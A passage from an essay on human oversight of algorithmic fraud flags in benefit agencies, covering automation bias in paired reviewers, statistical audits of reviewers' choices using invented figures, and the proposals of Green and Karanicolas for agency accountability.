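Skitka's group later tested 48 pairs and 48 individuals, and the pairs did no better than the people working alone. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other had to help watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. A supervisor who countersigns decisions between her own cases is in much the same position. Skitka also cites research on people's tendency to try less hard in groups. In one study, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes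 on a screen as people working alone.

The second reviewer is more likely to help if she decides without knowing what her colleague decided. Their disagreements could then also reveal selective action, for example if one of them is regularly harsher towards foreigners. However, an office with time to check 100 cases could check only 50 if two people reviewed each one in full, so it may be better to send a random tenth of the decisions to a second person. Two reviewers from the same office may also make the same assumptions.

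### Auditing the 575 flags

An office can compare its reviewers fairly if it gives them similar files. Suppose that every month a large agency receives ten lists like the one in the example, with 5,750 flags in total, of which 800 are correct. It randomly assigns 575 flags to each of ten reviewers, who each choose 100 to investigate.

One month's results are weak evidence of how well a reviewer chooses. A reviewer who chose blindly would find about 14 true cases a month on average, but if all ten reviewers chose blindly, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one of them found fewer than 8 or more than 20. Patil and colleagues report the common complaint that judging people by outcomes rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. That complaint would be fair if a manager awarded bonuses each month. After a year, luck matters much less. The table shows three invented reviewers who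 have each chosen 1,200 people. On average, 417 of every 1,200 flagged people are foreigners, and a flag is equally likely to be correct for foreigners and citizens.

| | True cases found | Foreigners chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Usual range for blind choice | 143–191 | 384–450 |
| Reviewer A | 170 | 420 |
| Reviewer B | 300 | 410 |
| Reviewer C | 240 | 960 |

Reviewer A adds no information to the flags. She may be choosing at random, or her doubts about people may be no more accurate than chance. Reviewer B knows something the flag doesn't show, and the office should ask her what it is.

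An auditor who counts only true cases would judge Reviewer C favorably and could miss signs that she treated foreigners and citizens differently. Suppose she investigated 960 foreigners, of whom 132 were true cases, and 240 citizens, of whom 108 were. She was right about 14% of the foreigners, no better than if she had chosen them at random, and about 45% of the citizens. She appears to have investigated foreigners without good grounds, but citizens only when she had them. She can't explain this by saying that the system flagged many foreigners or that hers had higher scores, because her colleagues received the same mix.

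This audit requires the full lists, the reviewers' choices and a reliable finding on whether each suspicion was correct. It doesn't require an explanation of the model. The finding must come from someone who doesn't know which reviewer chose the case. Otherwise a harsh reviewer could improve her figures by treating every missing document as fraud.

Comparing reviewers with each other won't reveal a prejudice they all share. The auditor can detect it by also checking a random sample of the flags that nobody pursued. Judging reviewers by their hit rates may also tempt them to choose easy cases, such as a father with an obvious mistake on his form, over important ones, such as a childcare agency with well-forged invoices.

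### The man who was wrongly chosen

The audit does little for a foreigner whom Reviewer C investigated without cause. She chose 80 foreigners a month, when blind choice would have given about 35. An auditor can say that her way of choosing added roughly 45 foreigners to her list each month, but not whether this foreigner was one of them. The finding also takes a year, and he may have spent months of that year waiting for his money.

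He might be no better off with Reviewer B. She found 300 true cases, so the other 900 people she investigated had done nothing wrong, and the audit rates her as excellent. Each of the 900 can learn from the audit that she is fair and better than her colleagues, but not what she thought was wrong with their claim. To learn that, they depend on the duties that apply to their own files, above all the duty to give a written reason and a fact they can check.

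### The agency's duty to justify the tool

All these duties fall on the reviewer, although someone else chose the system, the threshold and her workload. Green objects that human oversight policies shift responsibility from the people who made those choices to staff with little power over them. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man over a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief called the investigative work "sloppy". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, but its leaders had chosen to use a system that, according to Green, the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

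Green therefore wants the first duties to fall on the agency. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, is trustworthy and does not violate fundamental rights. It would also need evidence that staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed and that they make better decisions with it. The agency would have to publish this justification, and the public would have to review and approve it through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

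He thinks overrides can't make up for a bad tool, so an agency that expects its staff to reject a large share of the recommendations should improve the system or drop it. He also sees a near-contradiction in human oversight, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. That argument is persuasive when the staff and the algorithm have the same information, but less so when a hotline worker has just spoken to the caller.

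Green's proposal can seem to set a stricter standard for algorithms than for human judgment, since no agency has to prove that its reviewers' hunches work before relying on them. If the present practice is worse than the tool, a long approval process prolongs the harm. An agency may also struggle to show how its staff will use a system they have never had. A limited trial partly answers that objection. Northampton County's trial compared supervisors who could see a score with others who could not, which is the kind of evidence Green's test requires.

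*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) puts more weight on what happens after a trial begins. Karanicolas wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, but it doesn't necessarily express the Conference's views. He agrees that a human in the loop is an unsatisfactory safeguard, because human review is not always meaningful. He wants agencies to audit and honestly evaluate the systems they have piloted, publish their risk assessments and be willing to retire systems that don't work well. He also complains that existing policies lack clear performance standards and usable definitions of words like "fair" and "explainable".

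An agency could meet that complaint by naming its standards in advance. It might promise to switch a tool off if precision falls below 10%, or if reviewers catch fewer than half of the wrong recommendations that auditors insert. Officials who have spent years and a large budget on a system will find reasons to keep it, but this is harder when it fails a standard they chose themselves. Karanicolas warns, however, that risk-based regulation deals better with structural harms than with harm to individuals. An agency could meet all its standards and still owe the father an explanation of why it stopped his benefit.
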